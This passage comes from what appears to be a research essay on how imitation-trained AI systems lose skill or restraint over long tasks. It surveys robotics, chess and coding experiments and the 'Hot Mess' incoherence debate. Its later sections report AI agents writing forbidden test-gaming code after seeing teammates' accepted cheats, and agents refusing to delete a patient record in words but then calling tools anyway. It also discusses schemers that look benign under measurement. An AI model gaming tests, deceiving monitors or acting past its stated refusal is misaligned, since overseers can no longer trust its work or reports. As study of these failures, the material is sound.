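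The assurance is empirical and covers only modest disturbances, such as objects moved by up to 5 cm. "Safe" here means that the robot will probably finish the task as it was taught. The monitor therefore protects people from a robot that has lost competence, but it can't detect one that skilfully does something it shouldn't.

### A goal or a memorised motion

A smooth failure can look like the pursuit of an unintended goal. A robot arm that reaches past the bottle it was told to fetch and firmly grasps a tin of soup might be aiming for the soup, or it might be replaying a movement that used to end at the bottle.

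In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested three vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, on altered versions of a popular set of household tasks. The models scored above 90% on the original tasks, but two of them scored zero after some of the alterations, such as moving an object far enough.

To test whether a policy pursues a goal or replays a memorised motion, researchers can change the scene so that the same movement no longer leads to the same result. A policy that pursues the result will change its movement, while one that replays the motion will miss the result.

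| Change to the scene | If the policy pursues the goal | If the policy replays a motion | What Zhou and colleagues saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put soup where the salad dressing was | It leaves the soup alone | It picks up the soup | It picked up the soup |
| Take the dressing away | It searches or stops | It grasps at the empty spot | It grasped at the empty spot |
| Move the dressing | It reaches for the new place | It reaches for the old place | Mostly the old place |
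| Block the usual path | It goes round | It pushes into the obstacle | Not part of the test |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because a policy with the odd goal of fetching whatever is in that spot would also pick up the soup. The second row rules out that explanation, because there was nothing in the spot to fetch. The arm also made nearly the same movement when Zhou and colleagues replaced the written instruction with a meaningless string of letters. A model that could put a bowl on the stove, and could turn the stove on, failed when told to do one and then the other.

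These results suggest replay, with one exception. When objects were moved in one group of tasks, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time, while the other two models never succeeded. π0.5 also failed every time once the objects were moved far enough. We would expect a model pursuing a goal to reach for a moved object, but a model that had seen enough demonstrations could also do so by blending several memorised reaches. The blocked path in the last row would be a better test, because a model could not get round a wall by blending unobstructed reaches.

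Lowering the purchasing clerk's spending limit would be a similar test. The robots in these experiments mostly behaved like a clerk that keeps placing $4,900 orders after the limit drops to $3,000. That would be a nuisance, but a fixed rule could stop it, whereas a clerk that adapted to the new limit would be much harder to stop.

These tests differ from drift, however. In *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026) explain that an imitator can end up in unfamiliar situations because its own small errors accumulate or because the world differs from the one in the demonstrations. Moving a bottle is a change in the world. It shows what an imitator does off-distribution, but not what it does after a series of its own mistakes, which is the situation a drifting imitator is in.

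### Robots that could recover but don't

That history matters a good deal. *MOON* (2026) studies models that guide a robot through a simulated building by following written directions, using both the current camera image and a memory of what the robot has seen. The experimenters ran four such models. When a model strayed more than 2 metres from the correct route, they made two copies of the run. One continued as normal, and in the other they erased the model's memory, leaving only the directions and the current image.

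Over 915 such moments, when the robot had gone wrong, erasing its memory raised the share of runs that reached the goal from 13.7% to 28.6%. Erasing the memory of a robot that was still on its route cut success from 76.0% to 48.3%.

It kept the robot going straight. Just after a deviation, a program that knows the shortest path continued without turning in only 2% of cases. The four models did so in 48% of cases, and in 11% without their memory. This looks like another form of the stalled car's problem, in that both kinds of model follow what usually comes next when responding to their current position would have worked better.

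The experimenters largely ruled out the possibility that images of the wrong corridor misled the models. At a later set of 779 moments, removing only the images from after the deviation raised success from 13.1% to 16.3%, while erasing the whole memory raised it to 26.3%. Shuffling the images, or replacing them with images from another building, made almost no difference after a deviation. Filling the memory with noise still did more than half as much harm as the real images. The length of the memory seems to matter more than its contents. In the demonstrations, a long memory presumably meant that things were going well, so the models may have learnt to carry on whenever they had one.

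The models also had abilities that they rarely used. Normally each model takes its most probable action at every step. The experimenters chose 320 moments from which this had led to failure and had the models make eight new attempts from each, picking actions at random in proportion to their probabilities. At least one of the eight attempts succeeded in 30.3% of cases with the memory intact, and in 61.6% with it erased.

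Eight attempts give a model more chances to succeed than one, and outside a simulator somebody would have to recognise the good attempt. Some of the successes may also have been luck. But the models' parameters were the same in both conditions, so at least part of the failure came from how they used their skill. The models were still often incapable of the task, since in 38.4% of cases all eight attempts failed even without the memory.

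The experimenters then built a system that erases the memory when a second module classifies the robot as lost, and hands over to a version of the model trained by reinforcement learning to recover. This raised the success rate over whole runs by 5 to 6 percentage points. Intervening equally often but at random times gave worse results than never intervening, so the benefit came from intervening at the right time.

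### Chess skill that goes unused

The clearest evidence that an imitator may still have a skill it seems to have lost comes from chess. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small language models on 16 million games between people, written out as text. The models learnt only to predict the next character, and were given no rules, board or reward for winning. The larger one, with 50 million parameters, played legal moves 99.8% of the time and usually beat the weakest setting of Stockfish, a chess program.

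Predicting the moves in a game between people requires an estimate of their skill, since strong players and beginners make different moves in the same position. Karvonen tested whether the models formed such an estimate. A simple classifier applied to the larger model's internal activity could distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with about 90% accuracy, when the model's only input was the game so far.

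Karvonen then started games with 20 random moves, so the model had to continue from a position and game record unlike almost anything two sensible players would produce. It won far less often. In a second condition, Karvonen added a "skill vector" to the model's internal activity. This vector was the average activity over 2,000 games between strong players minus the average over 2,000 games between weak ones. The table gives the share of points won over 5,000 games in each condition, counting a draw as half a point.

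| Model and opening | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, normal opening | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Larger model, random opening | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| Smaller model, normal opening | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| Smaller model, random opening | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Raising the skill signal recovered about half of what the larger model had lost. Karvonen added the same numbers at every character of every game, so they could not have specified which piece to move. The ability to find better moves in those strange positions must already have been in the model's parameters. The model had apparently been predicting how bad players would continue a bad game. The classifier supports this interpretation, since it classified 99.4% of games with random openings as played by weak players.

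The other half of the loss is harder to interpret. Some of it may be real incompetence in unfamiliar positions. The vector may also be a crude way of restoring skill, and a random opening sometimes leaves one side in a position that no amount of skill could save. Also, 20 random moves created these positions, not the model's own play. The model's own blunders would be fewer and less absurd, so they would probably lower its estimate of the players' skill by less.

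Even so, this is direct evidence that an imitator can infer whom it is imitating from the quality of what came before, as in the example of the honest and crooked clerks. The result also differs from the one in navigation, where the content of the memory hardly mattered, because the chess model was sensitive to content and picked up incompetence from it.

An imitator that drifts in this way would look harmless but might not be. Suppose the purchasing clerk's muddled ledger leads it to predict what a careless clerk would do, and its work deteriorates for a week. A manager might conclude that it can no longer do anything complicated. Then an auditor adds a page of expert notes to the file, and it goes back to predicting what a competent clerk would do. We can't tell from the chess experiment whether its restraint would return at the same time, because the vector concerned only skill.

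### Buggy prompts and buggier code

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) had reported something similar three years earlier. It introduced Codex, a language model that OpenAI had trained further on public code. Codex wrote worse code after a prompt with subtle bugs than after a clean one, and the gap was wider in larger models. Telling it to write correct code helped only a little.

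The paper calls a system incompetent if it lacks an ability, and misaligned if it has the ability but does something else. It classes Codex's buggy code as misalignment, because Codex wrote better code after clean prompts and had learnt in training to continue text in the manner of whoever wrote the beginning. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) calls this unwanted imitation. It adds that larger models wrote more correct code after buggy prompts than smaller ones did, but improved even more after clean prompts, so the gap between the two kinds of prompt widened.

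The Codex paper acknowledges a weakness in this argument. A model that writes good code after a clean prompt might be unable to do so after a buggy one, because the bugs could impair its performance. The paper considers this unlikely because public code is full of ordinary bugs, so such prompts were familiar to the model. The chess experiment gives stronger evidence on this point, since the skill came back while the bad opening was still in place.

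Later tests confirm that bugs in the context make completions worse, but they leave the cause less clear. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) gave four models half-written programs and checked whether their completions passed a set of tests. On the first attempt, 41.1–54.9% passed when the beginning was sound, but only 0.5–3.1% passed when it contained a potential bug. In some cases the bug didn't change the models' usual completions at all, while in others the completions changed a great deal and still failed to work round it. When the completion doesn't change, the model is writing code that would have worked with a sound beginning but fails with the faulty one, which isn't imitation of a careless programmer.

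Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, studied a third possibility. They took real Java programs with bugs that had later been fixed, gave seven models all the code before the buggy line, and asked for the next line. GPT-4 got 12.27% of these lines right, compared with 29.85% for ordinary code. On average the models wrote about as many buggy lines as correct ones, and 44.44% of their bugs matched the historical bug character for character, rising to 82.61% for GPT-4o.

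The prompts in that study did not contain the bug, so nothing in them suggested a careless author. Many of the models had probably been trained on the faulty version and repeated it, which is closer to the robot arm reaching for a memorised location. Several of the seven were also post-trained. A model can write bad code because it infers that the author is a bad programmer, because it misses a flaw or because it reproduces one from its training data, and only the first of these resembles the chess result. To tell these causes apart, an experimenter would have to do what Karvonen did and try to raise the quality of the output without changing the prompt.

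### Little room for unsafe competence

None of these imitators schemed to get round a rule, but few of them had the chance. A chess model only outputs moves, so the worst it can do is lose or try an illegal move. A robot arm that has learnt to put dressing in a basket can't deceive a manager or exceed a budget.

Driving offers more scope for competently unsafe behaviour, because human drivers observe limits such as stopping at red lights and giving way. The benchmarks mostly don't measure whether cars observe them too. Gao and colleagues count a turn as passed even if the car runs a red light, because they want to isolate the skill of turning. Codevilla and colleagues' benchmark lets a run continue after the car runs a red light, unless it then hits something, although they counted these violations separately. A car that had become skilled at running red lights without hitting anything would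 therefore do very well on both.

How much a clean record should reassure us depends on how likely the test was to reveal the problem. Suppose we start out thinking there is a 50% chance that drifting imitators tend towards competent misconduct. If a robot-arm test would expose that tendency only 5% of the time, seeing no misconduct should lower our estimate to about 49%. If a test of an imitator working as a purchasing clerk, with real suppliers, a real spending limit and a manager on holiday, would expose it 80% of the time, seeing no misconduct should lower our estimate to about 17%.

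The models in these experiments were also narrow. Christiano's argument about exercised machinery already gave some reason to expect that an imitator trained on a few tasks would break down instead of finding a new way to succeed, so both sides of the dispute would have predicted the robots' memorised motions. π0.5, the one model that sometimes followed a moved object, was also the stronger model and had more varied training. That may matter, though a single comparison can't establish a trend. If broader training does turn replaying memorised motions into something more like pursuing a goal, a broad imitator could fail quite differently from a robot arm grasping at an empty shelf.

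## Experiments on how language models' errors grow over long tasks

Nearly all the language models tested on long tasks are post-trained, so most of these experiments give indirect evidence about imitators. The main exception is an experiment with small transformers trained only to copy a demonstrator.

### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a goal nobody intended, or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

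error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Error incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 if its mistakes aren't biased in any direction.

Suppose two versions of the purchasing clerk handle ten kinds of order above $5,000. The correct action is always to ask the manager for sign-off, but a clerk can also split the order, send it to the wrong supplier or lose it. Both go wrong 30% of the time. The first clerk always splits three of the ten kinds and always asks for sign-off on the other seven. The second asks for sign-off 70% of the time on every kind of order, and makes each of the three mistakes 10% of the time.

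One of the study's scoring rules, the Brier score, adds 2 points of error for each wrong choice here, so both clerks have an average error of 0.6. The first clerk never varies, so its variance and error incoherence are both 0. The second clerk's average behaviour is fairly close to correct, with a squared bias of 0.3² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.12. The remaining 0.48 is variance, so its error incoherence is 80%.

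### Longer reasoning, harder questions and larger models

The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. The models answered science and general-knowledge questions, fixed bugs in real software, and answered questions about AI risk, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. On all these tasks, the models' errors became more incoherent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions.

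Models also reason for longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length. The shorter and longer attempts were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer ones were considerably more incoherent.

Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general-knowledge questions of every difficulty. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar trend on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

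Setting a model to reason for longer usually made its errors slightly more consistent, but the difference in consistency between naturally short and naturally long attempts was much larger. Averaging several answers worked better than longer reasoning, with variance inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged. Actions are harder to average, since a clerk who has already sent five orders can't combine them into one.

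If these results carry over to drifting imitators, they suggest that benign failure is more likely. In Hägele and colleagues' example of such a failure, an AI means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

### Transformers that imitate an optimiser

In the experiment with small transformers, the demonstrator was a hand-written program that moved down a four-dimensional bowl-shaped surface, always taking a step of length 0.005 in the steepest downhill direction. The surface curved 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another. Hägele and colleagues recorded 20,000 of the program's walks, each 4,096 steps long, and trained transformers with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict the next step from the current position. Positions and steps were strings of digits, so the training was ordinary next-token prediction.

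They then let each model walk by itself for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. After every step, they added the model's prediction to its position and used the result as its next input. The models had never received a reward and drifted only through their own errors.

Error incoherence rose during the walk for models of every size. The smaller models followed the demonstrator's path for a while, then stagnated, and their error incoherence levelled off. Larger models stayed on the path longer, and the largest followed an example path almost perfectly. Increasing model size reduced bias much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

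The small models' stagnation looks more like the failure of the imitation-trained cars that stopped at a light and couldn't set off again than like a malign failure, in which a model would walk efficiently to the wrong place. The stagnation is some of the most direct evidence that a drifting imitator loses competence, but this evidence has two important weaknesses.

First, the models always chose the most probable digit, so repeated walks from one starting point would have been identical. Variance in this experiment therefore measures the scatter between walks from different starting points. A model that always stopped one unit short of the bottom would end at −1 when coming from the left and at +1 when coming from the right. The average would be 0, which is the bottom, so its bias would be 0 and its error incoherence 100%, even though it made the same mistake every time.

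The other weakness is that the demonstrator pursued one goal without following any limits, so the models had no restraint to lose. The recorded walks also didn't suggest a rival goal, whereas the coin's position at the end of the video-game level did. The experiment can therefore show an imitator losing skill, but not whether it would lose restraint first.

RobertM (2026) raised a related objection in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, arguing that the small models' bias came from a lack of ability, not from a tendency to pursue something else. Its decline in larger models would therefore be almost no evidence about misaligned superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that trends measured in toy systems have often held for much larger models and are a better guide than thought experiments. That is a good reason to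 run such experiments, but this one would need a second possible goal before we could infer much from its trend about which goal a model learns.

### What error incoherence leaves out

RobertM mainly objected that error incoherence is not what people ordinarily mean by incoherence. Under the paper's measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent, and a superb model counts as highly incoherent if its few remaining errors are scattered. One of the paper's authors agreed that the original term, "incoherence", had caused confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

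The difference matters because a system with high variance can still be dangerous. A third clerk might ask for sign-off 70% of the time and split the order 30% of the time. Each of its errors would be a competent evasion of the rule, yet its error incoherence would be 70%, not far below that of the clerk that made mistakes at random. If a clerk makes one particular mistake with probability p and otherwise acts correctly, its error is 2p and its squared bias is 2p², so its error incoherence is 1 − p. A clerk that forged approvals in 1% of cases would score 99%, however skilful the forgeries were.

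RobertM illustrated the objection with a model that has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asked why anyone should expect it not to pursue harmful goals coherently. Sohl-Dickstein answered that this would be a much better position, because any unintended goal would be less likely to stay the same across copies of the model or over time.

The point about copies is reasonable, since a thousand clerks with different aims would find it harder to work together. The point about time depends on whether errors within a single run tend to occur together. The author who proposed the new name acknowledged that the study had not measured this. Suppose a clerk evades sign-off on 10% of orders, and each run contains ten orders. If its lapses are independent, it will evade sign-off on all ten orders in about one run in ten billion. But it might behave perfectly in nine runs out of ten and evade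 sign-off on every order in the tenth. Its error incoherence on each order would be 90% in both cases.

David Johnston, a commenter who defended the paper, argued that high variance is still evidence against the view that capabilities generalise further than alignment. A skilled system with a wrong goal should usually fail in a consistent way, because it knows which action serves that goal best. If it picked a new goal at random each time, it might undo its earlier work. This is plausible for an agent that keeps its goals in its parameters. But an imitator can infer a character from the transcript, which remains available as the task continues. It could be honest in one run and dishonest in the next without undoing its own work in either.

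Another commenter pointed out that random behaviour can be skilful. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably, so a measure that treated every departure from one target action as an error would give that player a high incoherence score.

The two sides also disagreed about deceptive systems. Sohl-Dickstein said that a schemer would count as biased, because it consistently brings about an outcome its makers don't want. RobertM thought it would look friendly and incoherent while anyone was measuring it. The measure could detect such a system only if the tests included situations where the system acted on its real aim. Hägele and colleagues recognise that their method needs a well-defined right answer, which limits what it can reveal about hidden or open-ended goals.

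A second LessWrong post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, questioned the link between reasoning length and incoherence. Comparing attempts at the same question holds its difficulty fixed, but some wrong answers may take a longer argument to justify than others. Suppose a question has four options, and a short argument can make only two of them look plausible. Long attempts will then spread over more options than short ones, whichever model is answering. Length would correlate with incoherence even if longer reasoning did not cause it. The cause matters for a drifting imitator because its task can be long without being hard, as when a clerk works through a long series of easy orders.

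### Mistakes that make further mistakes likelier

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested models on a long series of easy steps. They gave each model a dictionary that paired many common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

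If accuracy stayed constant, a model that got 99% of steps right would have a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy, it would have the same chance of completing 693. Small gains in accuracy can therefore make much longer tasks possible.

However, accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. Sinha and colleagues marked a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so an earlier mistake could not make a later turn wrong through arithmetic alone.

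To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen proportion of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, so the length of the text was part of the cause. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further. They call this effect self-conditioning, where a model becomes more likely to make mistakes after seeing its own.

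Larger models handled long tasks better, but they were not better at handling errors in their history. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy still fell as the proportion of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at finding the most likely continuation of a text, and that the most likely continuation of a text full of errors contains more errors. This fits the result from the chess model, which played badly after a bad opening even though it could play better.

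Explicit reasoning removed the effect in this task. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the error rate in their history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for success instead of a likely continuation, or that the models may have ignored their earlier answers, since their written reasoning did not refer back to them. If the second explanation is right, the protection might not extend to tasks where a model has to consult its earlier work, such as keeping a ledger.

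Simpler remedies were less reliable. Telling models to check their earlier work helped some of them at first, but the checking used up context and introduced new errors. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked well, because the running total contained all the information it needed.

None of these models was a pure imitator. But if self-conditioning comes from predicting likely text, and reinforcement learning weakens it, pure imitators should be at least as susceptible. Their drift would then accelerate. The purchasing clerk's error rate, for example, would rise above 0.5% after its first few mistakes. The experiment can't show whether errors also lead to unsafe behaviour, because a model adding numbers has no rules to break.

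Sinha and colleagues also read other researchers' records of failed agents. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% in a simulated web shop and 48% in a simulated household. These figures are rough because people can often disagree about which step in such tasks was a mistake.

### When the mistake is also in the world

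The transformers walking downhill saw only their current position, so an error could affect their later steps only by changing that position. The models adding numbers were affected by their errors only through the text they read. An AI purchasing clerk can be affected in both ways. If it records a missing pallet of paper as delivered, the log contains a false entry and the warehouse is short of paper.

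In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects. They took 319 runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value in a plan, such as the wrong meal in a weekly menu. They froze each run, edited the agent's history without correcting the plan, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. The table shows how many of the next few entries the new agent got right.

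| History given to the new agent | Entries correct |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50% |
| Edited to show the agent entering the right value | 44% |
| Unedited, with an irrelevant note added | 51% |
| Unedited, with a note identifying the mistake and the right value | 66% |

The false history and the note both contained the right value, but only the note helped. The two edits also differed in who seemed to be speaking and whether the wrong value remained visible, which may partly explain the result. About 71% of the runs also used up all the steps they were allowed.

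A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Pakhomov and colleagues froze agents just after they had tried to change a database, then varied whether the change had happened and whether the agent's receipt reported success. A receipt reporting success cut the proportion of completed tasks from 45% to 28% when the change had not happened, and raised it from 38% to 49% when it had.

Clean histories helped Sinha and colleagues' models, but they could harm a clerk. Deleting the false delivery from its log would stop it from seeing its mistake, but would also remove its best clue to why the shelves are empty. A better remedy is to add a note that the pallet never arrived. The problem is harder when agents save lessons for later runs. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how a faulty lesson can shape the runs from which an agent draws its next lessons, so deleting the original doesn't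 necessarily remove its influence.

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, looked for drift in about 7,000 runs by 22 models on everyday software tasks. For each task, Lee listed the tools that most of the successful runs had used. After a model used a tool that wasn't on the list, its next choice was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the list too. Successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task looked alike for the first half, then gradually diverged. Some parts of a task may need unusual tools, though, which would make these choices cluster even if none caused the next.

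Each model tried each task three times. All three attempts failed in 65.0% of model-task pairs and succeeded in 12.5%, while the rest had mixed results. Lee argues that the mixed results reflect unreliability, not a lack of ability. Some of the consistent failures may also reflect unreliability, because a model with a 10% chance of success would fail all three attempts 73% of the time. Lee estimates that if the third of runs that had strayed furthest were restarted three-quarters of the way through, their success rate would rise by 8.8 percentage points. Restarting an AI clerk would not bring back an order that had already shipped.

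Errors don't always multiply. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 agent runs that contained errors. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, compared with 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none. They recovered from a second error 76.0% of the time when it was the same type as an earlier one, and 47.5% of the time when it was a different type. Practice at recovering may help, or some types of error may be easier to fix.

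Recovery from errors also seems to depend on the model. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models often reached the right answer even after experimenters inserted errors into their reasoning. By contrast, the four smaller models in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) solved fewer than 40% of problems even when told where the error was. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B made errors in 79% of its runs on one set of multi-step tasks and 96% on another, and often failed to recover.

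### Separating skill from goals

These studies mostly measured whether a model got the right answer, which doesn't show whether a failing model lacked skill or was pursuing something else. The two are hard to distinguish by behaviour, even with unlimited records of it.

A common way to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour is to assume that it usually, but not always, chooses what it prefers. In one standard version, the odds that a clerk splits an order instead of asking for sign-off are e^(β × d), where d is how much more the clerk values splitting the order and β is how reliably it acts on its preferences. If the clerk splits 73% of orders, β × d is about 1, but different values of β and d would produce the same records. The clerk might have a strong preference for splitting and act on it unreliably (d = 1, β = 1), have a slight preference and act on it reliably (d = 0.1, β = 10),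 or even prefer to ask but tend to do the opposite of what it wants (d = −1, β = −1).

An observer has to assume something about β to choose between them. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes that the usual assumptions are much simpler than the real relationship between people's preferences and their behaviour. A drifting imitator makes this problem worse, because its reliability and its apparent goals may be changing at the same time.

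A reader of *2-D Robustness* proposed trying to measure a system's skill separately by inferring its goal and then counting how much training a new system needs to match the original. More training would indicate that the original is more skilled.

Suppose one drifting clerk keeps paying the same invoice. The simplest reward that explains this behaviour is "pay this invoice". A new system could learn to do that almost at once, so the clerk has shown little skill. A second clerk keeps the shelves full while avoiding the manager. To match this clerk, a new system would have to learn the spending limit, how to split orders and how to write a convincing approval, which should take much longer.

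The method could misclassify a third clerk, which sends suppliers gibberish, as skilled. A reward for sending exactly that gibberish would fit the clerk's behaviour perfectly, and a new system might need a great deal of training to reproduce it. Allowing only simple rewards would help, because none would fit the gibberish well. The amount of training needed also depends on the new system's earlier training, since a model trained on human text might learn to split orders in a few steps. The first stage still relies on an assumption about how reliably the clerk acts on its preferences.

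The firm would learn more from lowering the clerk's sign-off limit if it repeated the test, for example by restarting the clerk 15 times from the same muddled ledger under each limit. If the clerk's orders varied widely in size under both limits, it would probably have lost its skill. If the orders clustered just below the limit in force in even a few runs, the clerk would still have the skill to evade the rule, no matter how high its error incoherence was.

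Even that result wouldn't establish that the clerk had a lasting goal. If the model was only predicting what a crooked clerk would do during Monday's run, a reward inferred from that run could be a poor guide to what the model would do on Tuesday.

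## Experiments on whether restraint weakens while skill remains

In goal misgeneralisation, a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its makers did not intend, even though they rewarded only the right behaviour in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) collects several examples. In one, an agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order that changed from run to run. It gained points for correct visits and lost points for wrong ones. During training, a partner bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learnt to follow it.

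Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway, steering skilfully round obstacles while its score fell further below zero. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, although it could see the points it was losing. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This failure was incompetence, and it lost the agent fewer points, since an agent that does nothing usually scores 0 or 1. The same agent could therefore fail competently or incompetently, depending on what was unfamiliar about its situation.

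An agent can also create the unfamiliar situation itself. In a grid game from the same collection, an agent earned points for apples while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields that destroyed monsters on contact. Its training runs lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present, so gathering shields made sense. When Shah and colleagues let it run for 200 steps, it often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields, so it gathered fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step runs, which included stretches without monsters, didn't have this problem.

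The shield collector met new situations only because its run was longer, so it resembles a drifting imitator more closely than the agent with the bad guide does. But it reached those situations through success rather than error, and both agents learnt from rewards. Shah and colleagues also designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the collection shows that goal misgeneralisation happens but not how often.

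To find out whether restraint fails before skill, an experimenter has to measure both in the same situation, and few experiments do. Suppose the purchasing clerk used to request sign-off on 99% of large orders and now does so on 60%. If it still adds up 98% of orders correctly, its restraint has weakened while its skill remains. If it gets only 60% of totals right, it may be misjudging which orders are large.

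### Cheating after a teammate's cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The experiments changed only what the agents read and left the model's parameters alone. Each agent had to write a program and could run a set of tests on it, but one test had the wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade code that singled out test inputs, and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote such forbidden code to pass the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

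When agents based on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier code. An automatic check had labelled code in the record "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

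| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% in the first row is probably so high because the team instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when their instructions included that statement, while only 4 of 68 agents working in teams cheated when theirs did not.

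Vaid did not score programming skill separately. The cheats had to work, so these agents were not producing gibberish, but an agent whose programming had deteriorated could still have cheated by listing the expected answers. Agents may also have learned how to cheat from the record. When Vaid showed lone agents a working cheat with no author or label, the number that cheated rose from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. Some of the apparent loss of restraint may therefore be greater skill at cheating.

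That can't be the whole explanation, because the labels affected copying even when the code was identical. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so agents seem to have read "accepted" partly as permission. But in one experiment where an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats still cheated.

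In one of Vaid's tests, the record presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, and 72 of 84 agents copied it. When the cheat appeared to be a teammate's, all 84 copied it. Apparent evidence that it has cheated before can therefore be enough to lead an agent to cheat, which fits the argument that an imitator infers its character from its own output.

In the other test, agents got a new problem and an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. So most of the effect depended on the transcript, much as the navigating robots' habit of going straight on depended on their memory.

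Some agents resisted cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted. It seems unlikely that it avoided cheating only because it couldn't work out how, since it correctly identified the fault every time. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2% of the rest. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

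Warnings helped too, especially before the system had approved a cheat. When a teammate named the faulty test and the rule in a message, 20% of agents still copied an unlabelled cheat, while 82% copied one the system had accepted. So a firm that wants its AI clerk to recover from a forged approval should flag the forgery before the payment system marks the order complete.

People also break rules more readily when they see others get away with it, and Vaid suggests that models respond to a group's approval in much the same way. If so, an imitator that cheats after reading about a cheat that others accept may be predicting people accurately, since a human clerk who learns that the whole office splits orders may well start splitting them too.

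### Agents that refuse and then act

A model can also keep its restraint in what it writes but not in what it does. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave seven older models tools for reading and writing files and running code, with up to ten turns per task. One task was to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Six of the seven refused in words, but four of those six then used the tools anyway. In one run, the agent called the request unethical, read the file repeatedly, and finally tried to run code to delete the record.

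Yu and colleagues counted any tool call on this task as unsafe, so a model that only opened the file scored the same as one that attempted the deletion. They ran each model only once under the main procedure and describe the study as a pilot.

Yu and colleagues included a rough check on skill. They recorded whether an agent made the same tool call three or more times in a row, and they also set a harmless task, calculating an average profit from a spreadsheet. Of the four models that acted after refusing, GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 got stuck repeating a call during the deletion task, and Llama 3.1 also got stuck on the harmless task. DeepSeek-V3 did not get stuck on either.

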